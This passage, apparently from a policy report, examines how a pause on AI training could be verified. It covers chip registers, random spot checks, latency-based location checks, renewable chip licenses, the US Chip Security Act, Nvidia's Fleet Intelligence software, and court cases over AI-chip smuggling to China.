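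An unknown owner is therefore usually a buyer too small or too poorly documented for Epoch AI to estimate separately. Epoch AI says the group includes specialist cloud companies, businesses that run their own servers, and the US national laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist cloud companies, operates openly and has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

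Knowing who owns a chip doesn't prove that the owner is complying. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns chips, but not where they are. Epoch's separate work on data centers has matched only about 15% of the total to particular facilities, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Smuggled chips may also have first been sold in apparently legal deals. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

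The first round of declarations is easier because honest declarations from just five companies would cover most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the declared total would soon be out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs, by Epoch AI's count.

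The data also begins in 2022, so it leaves out older hardware such as most of Nvidia's V100s. A count good enough for studying the AI industry can still miss many chips that matter under a strict pause.

### A register for new chips

New chips are easier to track because the records can begin at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten find a registry of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals they compare. The exception in their table is the Pause Button plan, which has a global registry of compute instead.

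Each chip would be added to the register when the packaging plant gives it an identifier. A number stored in the chip's circuitry is better than a printed label, which a thief can remove or copy. When a manufacturer builds the chip into a server, the manufacturer would link the chip's number to those of the board and the server. If somebody later removes the chip and leaves the server in place, the server's numbers would no longer match the register.

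Each transfer needs confirmation from both sides. Under the MIRI draft, governments must give the technical body 14 days' notice before chips move, and the body must approve the transfer, which inspectors may watch. For international shipments, both governments coordinate the route, custody and receipt. Unlike a simple list of owners, this chain of custody makes a named person or company responsible for each chip at every moment. If a seller in Taiwan ships 1,000 chips and the buyer in Texas signs for 990, the seller or the carrier remains responsible for the missing ten until somebody explains where they went.

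The register has to record who owns each chip separately from who controls it. Some data centers belong to joint ventures, and others serve as collateral for loans. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch tracks the largest developers' chip use separately in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For enforcement, the most important company to list is probably the one operating the building, since its staff can let inspectors in and show them the chip. The register should also list the legal owner and any large renter, because either could arrange to divert the chip.

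Between inspections, the location in the register is only what the operator reported, unless a technical check can confirm where the chip is running. The operator should also have to report any move within a facility, because an inspector with only a street address could spend days looking for one chip in a building that holds 100,000.

The records are most likely to go wrong during repairs. A data center may return a faulty board and receive a different one, while the original waits in a depot among spare parts. The register should keep the old entry open until the chip returns to service or inspectors certify its destruction. Before crushing a chip, inspectors would have to read its internal identifier, or verify its identity some other way if it no longer works. Otherwise, an owner could relabel a worthless old processor, present it for destruction and keep the real chip.

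Not everyone needs to see the whole register. A company could see its own entries, and a national authority could see its country's. The technical body would need enough access to compare countries' figures with factory output. For sales data, Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors examine limited samples rather than complete records. They also cite the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

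### Random spot checks

Inspectors can test a register without examining every chip. They draw entries at random and go to see whether each chip is where it should be. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that one check finds a missing chip is f. The chance that n independent checks all fail to find one is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

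If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The size of the register barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction f of the chips is missing, a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3 ÷ f checks.

That rule also explains why sampling is a poor way to find small clusters. The table shows how many checks it would take to detect the removal of enough chips to reach each training limit within a year, assuming a register of 20 million H100s.

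| Chips missing | What they could do | Share of register | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10^24 FLOP in a year | 0.0004% | about 750,000 |
| 800 | 10^25 FLOP in a year | 0.004% | about 75,000 |
| 80,000 | 10^27 FLOP in a year | 0.4% | about 750 |

The calculation requires inspectors to draw chips from the whole register. Because travel is expensive, they will be tempted to check many chips at a few sites instead. Suppose 100 sites each hold 1% of the chips, and every chip at one of them is missing. Inspectors who visit ten sites at random and check 30 chips at each make 300 checks but have only a 10% chance of choosing the empty site. To reach 95%, they would have to visit 95 sites. Drawing 299 individual chips from the full register achieves a 95% chance because it sends inspectors to about 95 of the 100 sites.

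An operator could also fool inspectors by filling the racks with dummy servers, a trick that figures in a US smuggling case involving Supermicro machines, or by putting copied serial numbers on old chips. If inspectors recognize only one fake in five, each check has a 0.2% chance of detecting one rather than 1%, and 299 checks give a 45% chance of detection. They would need about 1,500 checks to get back to 95%, and no number of checks would be enough if they couldn't recognize any fakes.

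Inspectors therefore have to test the chips as well as read their labels. They could time a sample of the chips on a calculation that an older processor couldn't finish as quickly. They would also need to check several sites on the same day, or ban transfers during an inspection, so that an operator couldn't move the same genuine chips from one site to the next.

Even perfect checks of this kind can only reveal that a registered chip is missing, because the sample is drawn from the register. To find chips that were never registered, inspectors have to pick serial numbers from factory and sales records and look for them in the register. This should work well for new chips, but for older ones it works only as far back as the sellers' records go.

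A missing chip isn't proof of cheating, since clerks mistype serial numbers and technicians swap boards without telling anyone. If honest errors affect 0.5% of entries, inspectors who check 299 entries will find one or two errors on average, and they would need time to investigate each case.

### Costs and confidentiality

The database should be cheap, since 20 million entries is small next to the vehicle registers that large countries already maintain. Inspecting the chips would cost more. If it took ten minutes to find, identify and test each chip, checking all 20 million would occupy about 1,850 inspectors for a year, not counting travel. That is a large inspectorate but a small expense for an industry whose leading clusters each cost billions of dollars. The checks would take less time if inspectors could test all eight chips in a server together, and more if they had to remove chips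 from their racks.

Owners would also bear costs. Small clusters would have to move into larger data centers, and governments or companies would have to build some of these. The 14-day notice for transfers would cost little when companies plan ahead. If a chip sat idle for the full two weeks, its owner would lose about 1% of a four-year working life, or roughly $300 for an H100 at 2025 prices.

Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than money. A rival government could use a complete register to target sabotage or missiles, and the register would include chips that belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. To address this, the MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. That makes the agreement easier to sign but relaxes the checks where a government could most easily hide a forbidden run.

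Companies would worry that competitors could learn their capacity and customers. Some of this information is already public, which is how Epoch can estimate it. But an exact list would reveal much more, including where a company was about to expand, and would also be useful to thieves.

One reply is to keep the detailed records in each country and share only digital fingerprints of them, as with the factory logs. A government would give the technical body a separate fingerprint for every entry. Foreign inspectors would then choose entries at random, and the government would disclose only those. A sample of 299 entries would reveal only 0.0015% of a register of 20 million. Inspectors would still have to compare the number of entries with factory output, because a government could leave chips out of the register from the start.

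Another objection is that verification without adequate restraint could centralize information and power, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action and limiting oversight to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. That limit would leave universities and small companies alone, and it would suit a ban at 10^27 FLOP. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, it would exempt clusters large enough to break the rule, so the authorities would have to register many more owners, causing more of the intrusion that Baker and colleagues want to avoid.

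## Checking from a distance where a chip is operating

A register records only where an owner claims a chip is. Location verification tests that claim by having a server in a known place send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply. Checking 20 million chips once a day would take only about 230 messages a second, so authorities could check every registered chip rather than a sample. But the result is usually a region rather than an address, and chips kept offline can't be checked this way.

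### Timing a signed reply

The method measures how long a chip takes to return a digitally signed reply. Each chip holds a secret key, a long number stored in protected hardware. The verifier holds a matching public key, which it can use to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server then stops the clock and checks that the right chip signed. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

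The time then limits the distance, since no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives one millisecond after the challenge left, the signal traveled at most 300 km there and back, so the chip is within 150 km. Light in ordinary glass fiber is about a third slower, which would reduce the limit to 100 km. A cautious verifier still uses the higher speed, because the owner might have a faster link. The table applies the formula to a server in Singapore, roughly 2,200 km from mainland China.

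| Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance | What it shows about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | In or near Singapore |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | Not in China |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | Could be in southern China |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | Could be almost anywhere in Asia |

Signing, routing and waiting in queues can only add to the measured time. An owner can slow the reply down, but that makes the chip seem farther away. Someone who has moved a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen can't make it reply to Singapore in five milliseconds. But a slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because a congested network would look the same.

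Using several servers narrows the region. If two servers 1,000 km apart each place the chip within 600 km, the chip must be in the lens where the two circles overlap, which is 200 km wide and about 660 km long. A third server off to one side could shrink this area further.

Engineers can get tighter estimates by assuming that messages move at typical internet speeds, but then they can't guarantee that the chip is within the estimated distance. Suppose the system assumes 100,000 km per second and so takes a ten-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 500 km. A chip 1,000 km away could reply just as quickly over a direct private fiber, though the light-speed limit of 1,500 km would still hold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that fast private links can make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

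Estimates of the precision vary widely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough for export controls unless the chip is close to a restricted country's border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a one-millisecond reply to a server there couldn't quite rule out China.

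Enforcing a pause requires more precise location checks than export controls do, because a hidden cluster might be in the same city as the declared facility its chips came from. Inspectors could put a sealed server inside each declared data center to act as a landmark. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, notes that a landmark very close to a chip could locate it very precisely. At that range, the time the chip spends signing its response becomes a problem, because every tenth of a millisecond adds 15 km to its maximum possible distance from the server. The chip would have to immediately send a response that only it could produce, and sign afterward.

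### Keys, servers and chips that don't answer

The location check works only if the chip's key stays secret. If someone extracts the key, a computer next to the landmark can answer for a chip on another continent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key than current chips have. While the key stays secret, the signature also exposes dummy servers, because a box with a copied serial number can't produce it.

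The server network is cheap. IAPS expects a simple software version to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald budget that much for the chips' firmware (their internal software) alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the highest figure is about 60 cents a year for each of 20 million chips, although putting a sealed server in every declared data center would cost more. The servers also need protection, because anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements.

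The hardest part is probably deciding what to do when a chip doesn't respond. It may be broken, in storage, on an isolated military network or in a smuggler's warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, so it can't detect diversion during shipping. They also cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 250 of 20 million chips would fail on an average day. Someone could steal the 80 H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year and report them as part of one day's failures.

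The rules therefore have to require an explanation for every silent chip. Owners would have a short grace period to allow for network faults, after which they would have to reconnect the chip or present it for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip, picked at random by serial number, to a nearby US embassy or similar office. They propose this as a separate check, but it would suit silent chips well, especially broken ones. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Under an international pause, the body that enforces the agreement would run the office.

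A video inspection is less disruptive than a visit. An auditor can direct a staff member with a camera through the building and ask at short notice to see a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald worry about live deepfakes, so they recommend unpredictable instructions and cameras that sign their footage. They rate a video inspection below an in-person one, but it would let a small inspectorate deal with many routine faults.

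Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, or for what. A customer in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the timing would be the same whether the chip was predicting the weather or training a forbidden model. Location checks therefore can't enforce the rules on this kind of remote access that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026. IAPS suggests that many chips reporting from one area could reveal a large cluster and roughly indicate how large a model it might train. That would help direct inspectors to a site, but they would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

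### Satellite positioning and renewable licenses

Satellite positioning is far more precise. Under good conditions, a GPS receiver can find its position to within about three meters. But someone can fake the signals for as little as $200, according to IAPS, and the real signals may not reach a chip inside a data center. GPS would be useful for tracking a crate with a cooperative carrier, but not for checking an owner who might be lying. Locating chips by nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi has similar security problems and would typically require an antenna.

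A renewable license goes further than either method because the chip would run only while it had a valid license, signed by an authority and good for, say, 30 days. Before each renewal, the authority could check the chip's location and whether anyone had reported it missing. If the owner took the chip offline, the license would expire and the chip would stop or slow down. IAPS describes a mild version, which would slow a chip's links to other chips until the owner explained an irregularity.

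Authorities have to find a chip that doesn't answer a location check, but a chip that needs an active license to run would become useless without one, even if nobody found it. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news report, cites a September CSET study as finding that location checks reveal smuggling only afterward and can't disable the chip. It adds that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans a bill for early 2027 that would require chips to have an active license to run.

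The license period has to be short enough that stolen chips can't reach the compute threshold before their licenses expire. At 40% utilization, 800 stolen H100s would perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days, just under MIRI's limit of 10^24. A stolen cluster of 80,000 would pass that limit in about nine hours, so even a one-day license would be too long, although a theft that large would be hard to miss. Short licenses also make outages more dangerous, because lawful data centers could shut down along with the smuggled chips if the license servers failed or someone took control of them.

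### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some kind of check on exported AI chips, but probably not this one. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have made the Commerce Department require location verification within 180 days. By July 2025, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had replaced that with a choice of periodic audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, timed replies to a landmark server, or other mechanisms the department approved.

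The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which keeps the list of methods the department can choose from and gives it up to a year to act. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move chips before inspectors arrive. The objection seems right, and it matters more because the department could choose audits instead of location checks.

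Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the annual defense bill. A version that its sponsor offered in June 2026 also orders an assessment of possible mechanisms (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland describes the requirement as a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. As of early December, Congress had not yet passed the defense package, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

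The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected the bill to require ten more government employees and $12 million through 2031. That would be enough to set rules and process reports, but not to investigate hundreds of unresponsive chips a day. The bill also covers only exports, while a pause would need the same checks on chips inside the United States and on those that China makes for itself.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

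Nvidia already has software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates a chip's location from chip data and network delays. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool for data center operators, and told Wccftech that it could indicate the country in which a chip was running. Operators install a small program that sends Nvidia readings from their servers, such as temperature, power use and errors. Nvidia has published the program's code and describes it as read-only, meaning it can't change the computer's settings.

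Participation was voluntary at first, but Nvidia has since pressed its customers to enroll. In November 2026, it reportedly required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enroll if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, Nvidia announced a wider compliance program that will require the software at all "neoclouds", or specialist AI cloud companies, outside the United States. Nvidia will also keep checking in person that products remain at customers' sites. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), one reseller said his firm would gladly adopt the tool if that helped customers get chips approved.

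Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000 chips, which is still only about 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 if each counts as one H100-equivalent. Voltgrid News reports that the company gave no start date for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it gave no penalty for ignoring it.

Few test results are public. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype on the H100, and Nvidia demonstrated its own system privately before releasing it. These results show that a chip can respond and that software can estimate its location. They don't show how often these systems would catch an owner trying to cheat, and a pause would depend on that.

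### Which installed chips an update could cover

An update could probably cover most Nvidia data center chips from the H100 onward, but with weaker security on the older ones. Fleet Intelligence supports the H100's generation, Hopper, and its successors, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It offers attestation, the signed proof that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, only on the two newer generations. The H100 is capable of attestation too, since Intel lists both it and the Blackwell B200 as compatible with Intel's own attestation service.

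A chip that has a key may not be able to keep it safe from a government laboratory. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware is secure enough, and think new chips might be necessary. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that any agreement relying on security features inside chips might require replacing insecure chips. Scher and Thiergart expect location checks for an international agreement to take two to four years, compared with about one year in Avellar and Grunewald's plan for export controls.

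Nvidia's list of supported chips leaves out the older A100 and V100. Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips would need separate systems from their own makers, and Huawei would be very unlikely to let Nvidia run the one for Ascend. Inspectors would have to check chips that no system covers in person or on camera, or make owners retire them. The owner of a smuggled chip can refuse to install an update, so the register remains essential, because nobody will notice that a chip has stopped responding if it isn't registered.

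### Objections from Nvidia, China and security researchers

In 2025 Nvidia publicly objected to switches that could disable its chips remotely, saying that "kill switches and backdoors" would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a serious argument against renewable licenses, which deliberately make a chip depend on outside permission. It applies much less to location checks, which only need the chip to respond to a request. IAPS stresses that these checks would let owners prove a chip's approximate location without giving regulators unrestricted access to it.

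The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment on his account. Its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers makes "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for country-level checks, though "untested" is still fair where owners are determined to cheat.

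China's cybersecurity agency has asked Nvidia whether its chips contain backdoors that would give the United States access. The Decoder reports that Nvidia denies this, and that software experts told Reuters location checks needn't weaken a chip's security. Those assurances might satisfy a commercial customer, but a Chinese official would still have to trust firmware from an American company. A joint pause would therefore need code that both sides could inspect and landmarks that neither controlled alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes another option, in which the chip works out its own position and discloses only that it is in a permitted area.

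Security researchers worry that a capable adversary could steal keys, take over landmarks or exploit optimistic assumptions about network speed. IAPS replies that a chip register combined with location checks would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most people outside a government. That is a good answer for export controls, where the usual opponent is a smuggling company, but under a pause the opponent may be a government that signed it, with its own laboratories, telecom networks and years to prepare. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing as a continuous first check, with video and visits to investigate anomalies. Against a government, inspectors would also have to visit some sites where every chip had passed the timing check.

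## How AI chips are smuggled and how investigators respond

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the largest test so far of whether a government can track AI chips after they leave the factory. Prosecutors say smugglers have evaded the controls by ordinary methods such as front companies and false shipping papers. In one way, the controls are harder to enforce than a joint pause would be, because Beijing has no reason to help. But they can succeed despite more smuggling, since they only have to slow China down, whereas a pause with a low compute threshold could fail if a few hundred chips got through.

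### The rules at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces the controls, began by restricting chips above a certain performance level. A year later officials tightened the limits to stop Nvidia and others from selling chips designed to fall just below them, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a license for exports anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but didn't formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies in Singapore and several other countries could buy advanced chips without a license.

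Chinese companies can also buy some advanced chips legally. In late 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell them the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Nvidia still needs a license from the Commerce Department, which decides case by case. According to HeadTopics, licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 shows approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These chips may not all have been delivered, but the number approved is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China through 2025.

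An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 ended most license-free sales of advanced AI chips to Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a license to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS chose these five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", in the rule's words. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exemption requires monthly reports (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). When officials review applications, they will weigh how well each country enforces its own export controls, and they have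 threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion (Asianet Newsable, *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*).

The same rule covers chips that never enter China but do work for Chinese companies. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, a figure also given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in 39 days and 10^25 FLOP in just over a year.

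The limit applies to one data center or to several linked ones, so a company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers might stay below it. Suppliers have a reason to ask data centers about their customers, because if a data center won't provide that information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, Katten notes. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

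Rules like these also have to be clear enough for a court to apply. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, though Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. A pause would need to define a chip's owner and user clearly from the first day, or the first defendants would dispute those definitions in court.

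### How smugglers disguise the buyer

In most of the alleged schemes, a company with no obvious tie to China orders servers from an American manufacturer. The order names an end user in a country the exporter can ship to without a license. Once the servers arrive there, a freight company sends them on to China.

One purchase in a case from autumn 2026 shows why smuggling is hard to catch at the border. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), a California dealer bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed that they went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and no one has alleged otherwise. A customs officer who opened the crates in Los Angeles would have found what the list described, because the lie was about where the servers would go after Kuala Lumpur.

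Other smugglers lie about the contents of a shipment. In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation centered on Texas, prosecutors say workers in American warehouses removed Nvidia's labels from chips, relabeled them with the name of a fake company, and described them in shipping papers as generic computer parts. Customs officers can catch this if they open the right box and recognize an AI chip, but they can do little about a false destination unless someone at the declared destination checks that the goods stay there.

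Prosecutors say the 27 servers were part of a much larger scheme, but that purchase alone would matter under a strict pause. With eight chips each, the servers hold 216 H100s, which would perform 10^24 FLOP in about four and a half months.

### The main court cases

Only a few of the defendants have admitted anything, but press accounts tend to report everything in an indictment as fact, so the table separates guilty pleas from charges. It converts dollar amounts into H100s at about $35,000 each, the price implied by the 27 servers, so the conversions are rough. The Supermicro servers included newer chips that deliver more computing power per dollar.

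| Case | Hardware | Rough size in H100s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion ordered; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | 71,000 ordered; 14,500 diverted | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million exported or attempted | 4,500 | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; Gong and Yuan charged |
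| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s allegedly exported; two later shipments stopped | 125 exported | Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen charged in November 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million allegedly exported | 8,500 | Lui charged and arrested in autumn 2026 |

The largest case involves the California server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and prepare false records naming itself as the user, and that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for China.

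The $2.5 billion is the value of the orders, and prosecutors do not say that all of those servers reached China. Their only figure for the diversion covers a few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went there. The true total lies between the two figures. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* nevertheless describes the charge as a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of technology.

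Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. No jury has weighed the evidence against Liaw, who pleaded not guilty, or Chang, who was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in August 2026, after an independent review, that its current senior managers hadn't known of the alleged scheme.

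Alan Hao Hsu, the central figure in Operation Gatekeeper, and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Even if all of that was hardware from Hsu's shipments, it would be only about a third of the total.

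Prosecutors charged two other men in the Gatekeeper case. They accuse Tom Gong, who owns a New York technology company, of running the relabeling. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who heads the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of organizing inspections of the mislabeled chips and discussing a cover story to get detained equipment released. The detention is one of the few cases in these records of officials interrupting a shipment in progress.

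Officers also interrupted exports in the case of Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never sold a house despite its name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that Janford's owners and two associates exported 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two later exports, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reported that the H200s had reached China. The department's account is more credible because the department is also asking a court to forfeit those 50 chips to the government, which would make little sense if they were in China.

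Janford is smaller than the other cases, with about $3.9 million in wire transfers from China, but its 400 A100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in under eight months. When enforcing export controls, it would make sense for an agency with limited staff to prioritize a $300 million case over one like Janford, but both would be serious breaches under the MIRI draft.

The newest large case is against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California and the dealer who allegedly bought the 27 servers. Prosecutors say he sold more than $300 million of servers to buyers in China, including the Chinese government, in 2023 and 2024, but agents did not arrest him until October 1, 2026. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).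 The charges remain unproven. If he is convicted, the maximum sentence would be more than 20 years, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

Actual sentences can be much shorter than the statutory maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported that a California court sentenced a man to a year and a day in June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips to China. One case is too few to establish the average, but it suggests that the maximum is a poor guide to the punishment smugglers expect.

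When the department announced the Supermicro, Gatekeeper and Janford charges, it did not explain what first made investigators suspicious. Nvidia says its cooperation with law enforcement has led to prosecutions. Tips, bank reports and informants may have led to the other cases, but the public record contains more about how investigators built the cases than about how they found them, so it is hard to judge how many similar schemes they missed.

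### Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Taiwan

The smuggling routes in these cases pass through the same few places, where authorities have begun to act. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). The B300 is much newer than the A100s and H100s in the American cases, so smugglers aren't limited to old stock. In March 2026, American prosecutors also accused three people of trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship through Thailand (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

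The main suspect in Singapore is Megaspeed, a cloud company that authorities have investigated for more than two years over whether it diverted chips to China. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US government put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist 17 months later, in November 2026, HeadTopics reports. A blacklist is useful for cutting off supply because it takes effect at once and requires less proof than a criminal conviction, but it does nothing about chips the company already has.

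Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That could help a great deal, because Malaysian officials can see whether a server that arrived in Kuala Lumpur ever went into a Malaysian data center. They may already have had such information about Earthmade, because one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers had gone on to China.

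### End-use checks and the fake servers

Officials usually test a stated destination with an end-use check, in which they visit the buyer. A visit before the sale can show whether the buyer is a real business with a use for the goods, and a visit afterward can show whether the goods arrived and are still there. The official typically asks to see the equipment, compares serial numbers with the export papers and questions the staff.

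The Supermicro case shows how a smuggler can prepare for audits and inspections. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, after the real ones had left for China. Supermicro's compliance team audited the stock in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers, and packed the dummies into the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Indian Express reports that Sun staged servers and made false statements to a Commerce officer in December 2025. Prosecutors describe the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection and do not claim in their announcement that it worked.

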